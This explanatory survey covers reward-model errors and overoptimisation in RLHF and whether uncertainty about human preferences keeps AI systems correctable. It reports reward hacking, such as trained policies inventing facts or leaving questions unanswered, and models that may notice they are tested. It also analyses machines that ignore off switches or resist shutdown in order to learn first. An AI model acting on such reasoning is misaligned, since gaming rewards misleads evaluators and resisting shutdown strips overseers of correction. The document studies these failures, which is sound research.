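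*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes trusting some comparisons less than others by adjusting the rationality parameter, another name for the temperature, according to how likely the responses are to trigger a bias. This can help if less biased comparisons provide evidence about the same features. If every relevant comparison has the same bias, the adjustment can make matters worse, because a learner that assumes raters are less decisive will infer from the same choices that the worse answer is ahead by a larger margin.

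Developers can also collect better evidence. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings based on partial observations with expensive ratings from people who see everything. A developer who suspects length bias could write pairs of answers that differ in length but are equally good. If raters pick the longer one 82% of the time, the bias adds about 1.5 points to its reward, and the developer can subtract them. This works as long as raters have the same bias on harder questions, where nobody can be sure that two answers are equally good.

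## What happens when a slightly wrong reward is optimised hard?

Developers can correct only the biases they know about, so some error remains in the learned reward. Training then moves the policy towards responses with high scores, and some of those scores are high only because the reward model is wrong.

Suppose a reward model is right about every response except one flawed kind, which it overrates by 10. The reference policy produces the flawed kind once in a thousand responses, so the reward model's average error is 0.01. In a test on fresh comparisons, about one pair in 500 would contain a flawed response. But if a policy produces only flawed responses, the reward model's average error on them is 10, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only $\log 1000\approx 6.9$ nats.

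### Why a small average error isn't enough

Developers usually measure the error on responses from the reference policy, while the trained policy produces those responses in different proportions. Let $r^\star$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one and $\varepsilon^2$ the mean squared error under the reference policy. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb E_\pi|\hat r-r^\star|\ \le\ \sqrt{C^\pi\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

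The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is 1 for the reference policy and grows as a policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In the example, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.1 and $C^\pi$ is 1,000 for the policy that gives only flawed responses. The bound is therefore 10, which equals that policy's average error.

A small average error does limit the harm if optimisation can't change the policy much. If no response becomes more than ten times as likely as before, the average error after optimisation can't exceed ten times 0.01, or 0.1. In principle, developers could also make the average error so small that even the rarest response must have an accurate score. But a long text can have a probability below $e^{-1000}$ under a language model, so no realistic test could show that the error is that small.

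More careful algorithms can't remove the problem entirely. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any algorithm and any coverage coefficient $C$ of at least 16 that some policy attains, there is a problem instance in which the algorithm's regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. The regret is relative to a policy with a coverage coefficient of at most $C$.

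Suppose two rare kinds of response each make up one in a thousand, and the reward model gives both a score of 5. One kind is truly worth 10 and the other 0, and everything else is worth 5 or less. The mean squared error is only 0.05. An algorithm that uses only the scores can't distinguish the two kinds, so in the worse case, where the kind it favours is worth 0, it averages at most 5, while the best policy gets 10.

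A learned reward can correlate with quality and still be highest for the worst output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a model that produces three outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward correlates positively with acceptability overall, but a spurious feature makes it highest for the third output.

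### What the KL penalty does

To see what the standard defence does, add some detail to the first example. Half of the ordinary responses are good and worth 1, and the other half are worth 0. The flawed responses are truly worth −5 but get a score of 5. The best policies under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ are then:

| Penalty $\beta$ | KL from reference, in nats | Share of flawed responses | Average score | Average true reward |
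| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.9% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 7.4% | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% | 4.34 | −4.06 |

As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising, while the true reward first rises and then collapses. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

The collapse is sudden because a response's odds depend exponentially on its score. An error of 10 in the score multiplies the odds by 148 at $\beta=2$, about 22,000 at $\beta=1$ and 485 million at $\beta=0.5$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the resulting loss.

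The same thing happens without training if a developer samples several responses and shows the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. In the example, the average true reward is 0.94 for the best of 10 responses, 0.43 for the best of 100 and −2.79 for the best of 1,000.

A tight enough limit on the KL divergence does bound the harm here. A policy within 0.1 nats of the reference can produce flawed responses at most 4% of the time, so its average error is below 0.4. But such a limit rules out most of the improvement developers want from training.

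### When rare errors are extreme

Even a tight KL limit can fail if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Their construction gives a probability of $c/t$ to responses whose errors exceed $t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, however large $t$ is. What it costs in KL divergence depends on the tail:

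| Probability of an error above $t$ | KL cost of adding 10 points, $t=1{,}000$ | KL cost of adding 10 points, $t=100{,}000$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 0.15 nats | 0.0024 nats |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | About 10 nats | About 10 nats |

If the errors have a heavy tail, the policy can behave almost exactly like the reference policy and, very rarely, produce a response with an enormous score. If true quality has a light tail, the policy's average true quality then stays close to the reference policy's. This is the "catastrophic Goodhart" of the title, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once people target it. If the errors have a light tail, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average error, which vanishes as the divergence approaches zero.

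Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward of the best penalised policy grow without limit.

The independence assumption matters. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard bell curve. Scores for responses with a quality between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other scores are exact. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But because only mediocre responses can be greatly overrated, selecting for ever higher scores gives an average quality of 0, the same as no selection.

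To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, the researchers used two open reward models, of about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random token sequences. They also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous.

They then searched for texts with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is reassuring about those two models, but the tests measured the tail of the scores, not of the errors, and a stronger search might find worse texts. A bounded reward also rules out the catastrophic case, but not the collapse in the previous table, where no error exceeds 10.

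### The chi-squared penalty

An alternative is to penalise the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in each response's relative probability. The coverage coefficient, which controls how far an error can grow, equals one plus a multiple of this divergence, so the penalty also limits the coefficient. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the best policy under this penalty multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows roughly in proportion to its score, instead of exponentially.

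We can compare the two penalties fairly in the example by setting the strength of the chi-squared penalty so that both would produce good responses equally often if there were no flawed responses. The share of flawed responses in the three trained rows of the first table then falls from 0.9%, 7.4% and 84% to 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.8%. As the chi-squared penalty weakens, the average true reward rises from 0.60 to 0.70 to 0.84 rather than collapsing. It would eventually collapse if the penalty kept weakening, since a penalty about 65 times weaker than the weakest of these gives flawed responses 40% of the probability.

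The chi-squared penalty also stops the heavy-tailed construction. With the tail $t^{-3}$, moving $t$ from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the KL penalty to almost zero but raises the coverage coefficient from about 100,000 to 10 million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves reward bounds for a wider family of penalties based on Rényi divergence. At order 2, Rényi divergence is the logarithm of one plus the usual chi-squared divergence. The bounds cover tails that fall like $e^{-t^\theta}$ with $\theta$ below 1. In the paper's experiments with artificial heavy tails and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order penalties kept the learned and true rewards in closer agreement than KL did.

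#### From penalty to algorithm

Huang and colleagues turned the idea into χPO, a version of DPO with one changed line. Where DPO uses the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, χPO uses that logarithm plus the ratio itself, and it also clips extreme values. With $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen penalty, its loss relative to any policy $\pi^\star$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

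$$V\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible true reward, $V$ is an upper limit on the reward differences the policies can express, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The bound depends only on the coverage of $\pi^\star$, whereas DPO needs global coverage.

They illustrate the difference with four responses. A safe response is worth 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two others have a probability of $1/(2n)$ each, and the learner knows that one of them is worth 1 and the other 0. The fourth is worth 0 and makes up the rest. There is a substantial probability that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner then has to guess which one is worth 1.

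Suppose $n=1{,}000$ and the learner guesses wrong. DPO with $\beta=0.072$ then gives the worthless rare response half the probability, and a smaller $\beta$ makes this worse. With $\beta=0.03$, χPO gives that response only 0.8% and loses about 0.004 compared with the safe response. In this example, DPO could limit its loss to about 0.03 with $\beta$ near 0.145, but the paper also constructs a harder case in which DPO doesn't perform well with any $\beta$.

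The theorem assumes the Bradley-Terry model and realizability, so it covers errors due to limited data but not biases that raters share. Suppose raters overrate long answers, and the reference policy gives long answers half of the time. Switching to long answers entirely raises the coverage coefficient only from 1 to 2 and the KL divergence only from 0 to 0.69 nats. Neither penalty offers much protection, because the overrated responses are common under the reference policy. Huang and colleagues prove that a guarantee depending only on the coverage of $\pi^\star$ is impossible when preferences don't follow any Bradley-Terry reward.

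Developers can apply the same penalty without training a new policy. The 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues does this with rejection sampling, which draws many responses and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the new method's didn't fall. For agents that take many steps, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies a chi-squared penalty to how often a policy visits each state. This often gave a higher true reward than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

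### What experiments found

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation systematically on GPT-3 models. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies for the proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

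$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

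A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

The labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score, so they contained no noise and no shared bias. The decline came from what the proxies failed to learn. Simple random error can't explain it, because if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real and the gold score never falls.

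*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports that the pattern is consistent across methods and model sizes.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments show a milder decline under standard settings, but much of the apparent improvement still isn't real. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained open Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The gold reward was the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. They trained the proxies on preferences labelled by the gold reward, and trained each policy for 600 steps with a weak KL penalty.

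Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and the gold reward fell further in a run with a weaker penalty. Their analysis of training covers divergences up to 64 nats, compared with 6.9 nats in the opening example.

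Two proxies were equally accurate on fresh comparisons (79.8%) but led to opposite faults. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The Llama proxy gave high scores to answers that looked diligent. Policies trained on it left 67% or 98% of factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy's model family, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The usual accuracy test would not have revealed either fault.

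When the researchers picked the best of 64 responses, increasing the training data from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs cut the share of the apparent gain that wasn't real from 42% to 17%. These figures may not carry over to the largest systems, because the models are small and a gold reward model can share faults with its proxies.

Collecting new preferences as the policy changes also helps, up to a point. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank with each round of retraining, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that a reward model trained only on an expert model's numerical scores was overoptimised within 200 training steps in every round, although each update corrected it. A reward model that also learned from the expert's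 written feedback was more robust.

Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, has connected this problem to much larger risks. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned that training rewards models for high scores more than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary (2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

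The experiments above support only the claim that optimisation finds the errors in a reward. They don't test whether a model would deliberately deceive its evaluators. If it did, gold scores would be less reliable too. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested.

### Do ensembles and Bayesian reward models help?

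A developer can train several reward models and distrust the responses on which they disagree. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that if the models are independent draws from the same training process, the true reward from optimising their average approaches a limit at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ models. The limit is the true reward of a policy optimised against the process's average reward model. If that average is correct, that policy is as good as one trained on the true reward under the same KL penalty. Adding more models doesn't remove a bias that they all share.

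Experiments fit this account. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but fail to prevent several real hacks. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of two scores from proxies in different model families. Judges preferred its answers to the starting policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training on one proxy.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) approximates a posterior over a small set of added network weights to account for uncertainty in the reward model's scores. This reduced overoptimisation in best-of-n more than ensembles did, and in RLHF without a KL penalty it gave the highest gold reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model to avoid overestimates, and found that policies trained on it needed no KL penalty. Too much caution can also lower performance.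 In tests in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard method that trains the policy against the worst plausible reward reached a lower peak gold reward than ordinary training.

Uncertainty estimates work best when the error comes from missing data. In the opening example, a training set of 1,000 comparisons would include about two flawed responses. Reward models trained on different samples would probably score such responses differently, and a cautious learner would avoid them.

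Ensembles don't help when all their models are built on the same wrong assumption about how raters give feedback. In the earlier example, the length-biased raters' choices put the long answer ahead by 0.5, although the short answer is worth 1 more. If each model in an ensemble is trained on 10,000 comparisons of the two answers, its estimate of that lead has a standard error of 0.02. The models' estimates are therefore nearly identical, and even the bottom of a 95% interval has the long answer ahead by 0.46. A Bayesian reward model that uses the same likelihood has the same problem.

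An ensemble could reveal this error if its members were built on different assumptions about people. A model that allowed for a length bias of 1.5 would put the short answer ahead by 1 and clearly disagree with the others. But the comparisons alone wouldn't be enough to tell which model was right.

Checks against better judgements can help. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's score with the gold reward for a random 20% of training responses, and added a small penalty when the proxy had overrated them. This raised the win rate from 66.6% to 71.4%. Rare checks with large penalties hardly improved on no checks, even though the average penalty was the same. With real raters, the better judgements would have to come from people or tests that don't share the raters' bias.

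## Does uncertainty about human preferences still keep a system correctable?

An error in a learned reward does less harm if people can stop the system when they notice something wrong. Some researchers argue that a system will accept being stopped if it is unsure what people want, because an attempt to switch it off is evidence that its plan is bad. This is true in a simple model, but the result depends on the system's prior and its model of human behaviour, so misspecification can undermine it too.

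### The off-switch game

The argument comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their game is an example of an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward function but only the person knows it. The machine is considering an action worth $U$ to the person, and it has three options:

- Act at once, which is worth $U$.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth $U$, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.
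- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational person allows the action only if $U$ isn't negative, so waiting avoids every bad outcome and keeps every good one. Its advantage over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb E[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb E[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

A machine has an incentive to let a person switch it off whenever it sees some chance that its planned action is good and some chance that it is bad, even if it is nearly sure the action is good. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) objects that a machine might not value learning, and that even one that does might not learn people's actual preferences.

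#### When the person can make mistakes

Suppose the machine gives an action an 80% chance of being worth +1 and a 20% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 on average. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.8(1-e)-0.2e=0.8-e$$

The machine therefore waits only if $e$ is below 20%. Above that level, it would still calculate that the action was probably good after the person pressed the switch, so it has no reason to let the person choose.

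Now suppose the machine is mistakenly 99% sure the action is good, when the real chance is still 80%. By its own calculation, acting is worth 0.98 and waiting is worth $0.99-e$, so it now waits only if the person's error rate $e$ is below 1%. If the person errs 5% of the time, the machine acts without asking and gets 0.6 on average, when waiting would have given 0.75. The harmful action goes ahead in 20% of cases instead of 1%. If the person did press the switch, the machine would still be 84% sure the action was good and would treat the press as a probable mistake.

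Such overconfidence arises easily, because a posterior narrows around the best-fitting reward whether or not that reward is true. In the length example, 100 comparisons typically left the odds at about 700,000 to one in favour of the wrong candidate. A machine with those odds would let someone replace the long answer with the short one only if that person erred less than about once in 350,000 decisions. Overestimating people's error rate has a similar effect. In the 80% example, a machine that estimates the person's error rate at 25% won't wait, even if the real rate is 5%.

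Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a logistic curve $\pi(U)$ for the probability that the person allows the action. If the machine's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of the curve and a correction is a decision that overrides the machine's best guess. The first term is large if the machine is uncertain and the person's decisions depend strongly on $U$. The second is what corrections would cost if they were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

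Developers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. But some uncertainty is essential. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a machine that estimates a person's reward from signals, and concludes that a machine learning model that ignores uncertainty risks disabling its own off switch when people are imperfectly rational.

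### Carey's faulty reward functions

A machine can be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the machine's reward function, so that the machine values the risky action at 54 when the true value is −50.

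The faulty machine is still uncertain, but only about whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however the person plays. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects to gain by ignoring it.

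Carey then considers a machine that developers have hard-coded to obey the switch. The person can order the safe action and switch the machine off if it starts on the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. This works only if the machine can't avoid situations where the switch is available. Developers could give the machine extra reward equal to whatever it expects to lose by being switched off. In Carey's examples, the machine then accepts the switch if avoiding it brings a small loss, but avoids it if doing so brings a small gain.

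Carey also states that a wrong prior can cause these failures but doesn't work out an example. Suppose an action is bad, the machine's prior gives a 99.99% probability that it is good, and the person errs 1% of the time. If the machine treats the person's errors as independent, one press of the switch lowers that probability to about 99%, a second to about 50%, and a third to about 1%. Repeated correction can therefore overcome this prior if the machine can still receive it. If the prior gives no probability to the action being bad, no number of presses is enough.

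An off switch is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so Carey argues it shouldn't depend on the prior and the reward function being free of serious errors. Carey recommends a small module that developers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove.

### When obedience is better than inference

Always obeying has a drawback too. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives an order in each round, infers the person's reward from all the orders so far, and then decides what to do. Always obeying is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person sometimes errs and the machine's model is right, the best such machine does better on average than one that always obeys, and as it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are actually best.

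This advantage can disappear if the machine's model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, suppose a car can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its reward function is a single weight multiplied by speed. A positive weight makes fast best and a negative weight makes slow best, so no nonzero weight makes medium best. A passenger who cares about both comfort and arriving on time may always order medium, but the car will treat each of those orders as a mistake.

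In simulations with 10 actions and 10 relevant features, machines whose models lacked some of those features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Machines whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model and still learned the correct reward. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

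They also found that a wrong temperature doesn't change the actions of a machine that uses maximum likelihood. It may change the actions of a machine that acts on the average of its posterior, because the assumed reliability of the orders determines how much they weigh relative to the prior. Averaging is therefore less robust to this error than maximum likelihood, even though it is optimal when the model is correct.

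### Repeated decisions and private information

The off-switch game lasts one round, and asking the person has no downside. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes these assumptions. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the person responds to the first proposal by ordering a shutdown, the machine may prefer to stay on, do nothing for that round and then propose something else. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut off" fixes this example, because an order to shut off then means that no other action is worth trying. If each question takes up the person's time, the machine will sometimes act without asking. These failures are often mild, because the machine pauses or acts cautiously and is unlikely to carry out the plan the person rejected.

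Private information can also make deference suboptimal, even if the person is rational and the model is correct. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

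| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs older code at once and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

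Whether a person can correct a system also depends on how the system interprets their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who each have one block left to place. A square needs both blocks at the side, while an L shape needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone building an L could start with either block, so a block at the side is only twice as likely if the person wants a square. If the robot begins more than two-thirds sure that the person wants an L, it is still more than half sure after seeing a block at the side, and it puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the robot fills the side. They build an L either way, so a person who wants a square can't correct the robot.

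A robot that assumes the person is trying to be informative avoids this. It infers from a block at the side that the person wants a square, because someone who wanted an L would have started on top. If the person is fully rational, this works from any initial belief that doesn't rule out any of the goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove the general result only for games in which each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. But someone who wants an L and isn't trying to send a signal may start at the side, and the robot will then build a square.

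### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their game is limited because the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn what people want in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns this into a general objection.

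Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to three candidates for what people want. Pursuing the right one is worth 1 and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0. If people switch the machine off and carry on without it, they achieve 0.6. Guessing now is worth 0.33 on average, so being switched off is better than guessing. But if the machine can resist, observe people until it identifies the right candidate, and then pursue that one, the expected value is nearly 1. A machine that takes this option into account has a reason to resist from the start.

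If one of the three candidates is correct, people end up with more of what they want than if they had switched the machine off. If none is correct, the machine's expected value is still near 1, but the result may be worthless to people. Its initial uncertainty then gives no lasting protection, because it was only between wrong candidates.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied to this objection in an exchange with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell made two main points about shutdown:

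- Continuing to observe is itself an action. The machine would propose it and let people refuse, unless it was already certain of their answer.
- A machine becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gives the true one zero probability. If the prior excludes the truth but includes a reward that gives people 99.9% as much, they would still probably do far better than without the machine.

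Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. Yudkowsky doubts that any learning rule people now know how to state would lead the machine close to human values. A correct rule would make the machine safe to leave running, but if the rule had an error, people couldn't switch the machine off to fix it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement seems to depend on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

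Russell's point about priors doesn't cover a wrong feedback model, which overturned even a strong and correct prior in the length example. But Yudkowsky's claim that every known rule ends far from human values is an unproven judgement, and small errors in a feedback model sometimes cause only small errors in the reward. His objection still shows that uncertainty can't replace a good model once the machine has learned all it can. Uncertainty is more useful earlier, while people still know things that the machine expects to learn from them.

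*The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a machine in an assistance game is unsure which utility function a person has, but not whether people have utility functions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses Christiano's proposal that developers train a system to be correctable directly, by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. A system trained this way wouldn't need to infer from its uncertainty about people's preferences that deferring is worthwhile.

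### Can a learner notice that its model is wrong?

A machine that could detect faults in its model of people could return to obeying them. Statisticians look for faults in a model with posterior predictive checks, in which they simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether the real data look similar.

In the earlier example with A, B and C, the fitted model predicts that A beats C in 70% of comparisons, but the real figure is 40%. In 100 comparisons, the model predicts 70 wins for A, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. The real count would be near 40, which is far too low to be chance variation if the model were right. But a developer who checked only each response's average win rate would find nothing wrong, because the model's averages are correct.

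In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues treat low apparent rationality as a warning sign. Their robot estimates how well its best candidate explains the person's behaviour. If the fit is poor, the person seems irrational, and the robot relies less on what it has inferred. In the car example, the passenger always orders medium speed, but no weight gives that order a probability above one third. The best-fitting weight is zero, so the passenger seems to choose at random. Even that weight gives ten medium orders in a row a probability of only one in 59,049.

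In the off-switch game, a machine that models a person as frequently mistaken stops deferring to them. If the car treats its passenger's apparently random choices as truly random, it will ignore the passenger, even though the fault is in its own model. Low apparent rationality is a useful warning only if developers treat it as a reason for caution. They also need to fix the scale of the reward in advance, because weak preferences and unreliable choices can produce the same data.

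Milli and colleagues propose that the machine obey by default and test whether its model of the human is missing features. It obeys the first few orders and checks whether a reward fitted to each order alone would have led it to the same action. With the right features, maximum likelihood nearly always passes this test, so a low score suggests that features are missing and the machine should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this approach did better than the ordinary method when features were missing and equally well when they weren't.

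Some errors pass all such tests. In the length example, the wrong candidate predicts the raters' choices perfectly, so the raters appear normally rational. Finding the error takes evidence beyond the raters' behaviour, as with other biases that behaviour alone can't separate from values.

Carey describes an error that the test by Milli and colleagues would also miss. A person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the machine's software records both as the same action. The machine predicts every choice perfectly during the trial period. Once it acts for itself, it carries out the worse of the two whenever it selects that recorded action. If the better one was shutting down, the machine could ignore shutdown orders forever while its records showed perfect agreement with the person.
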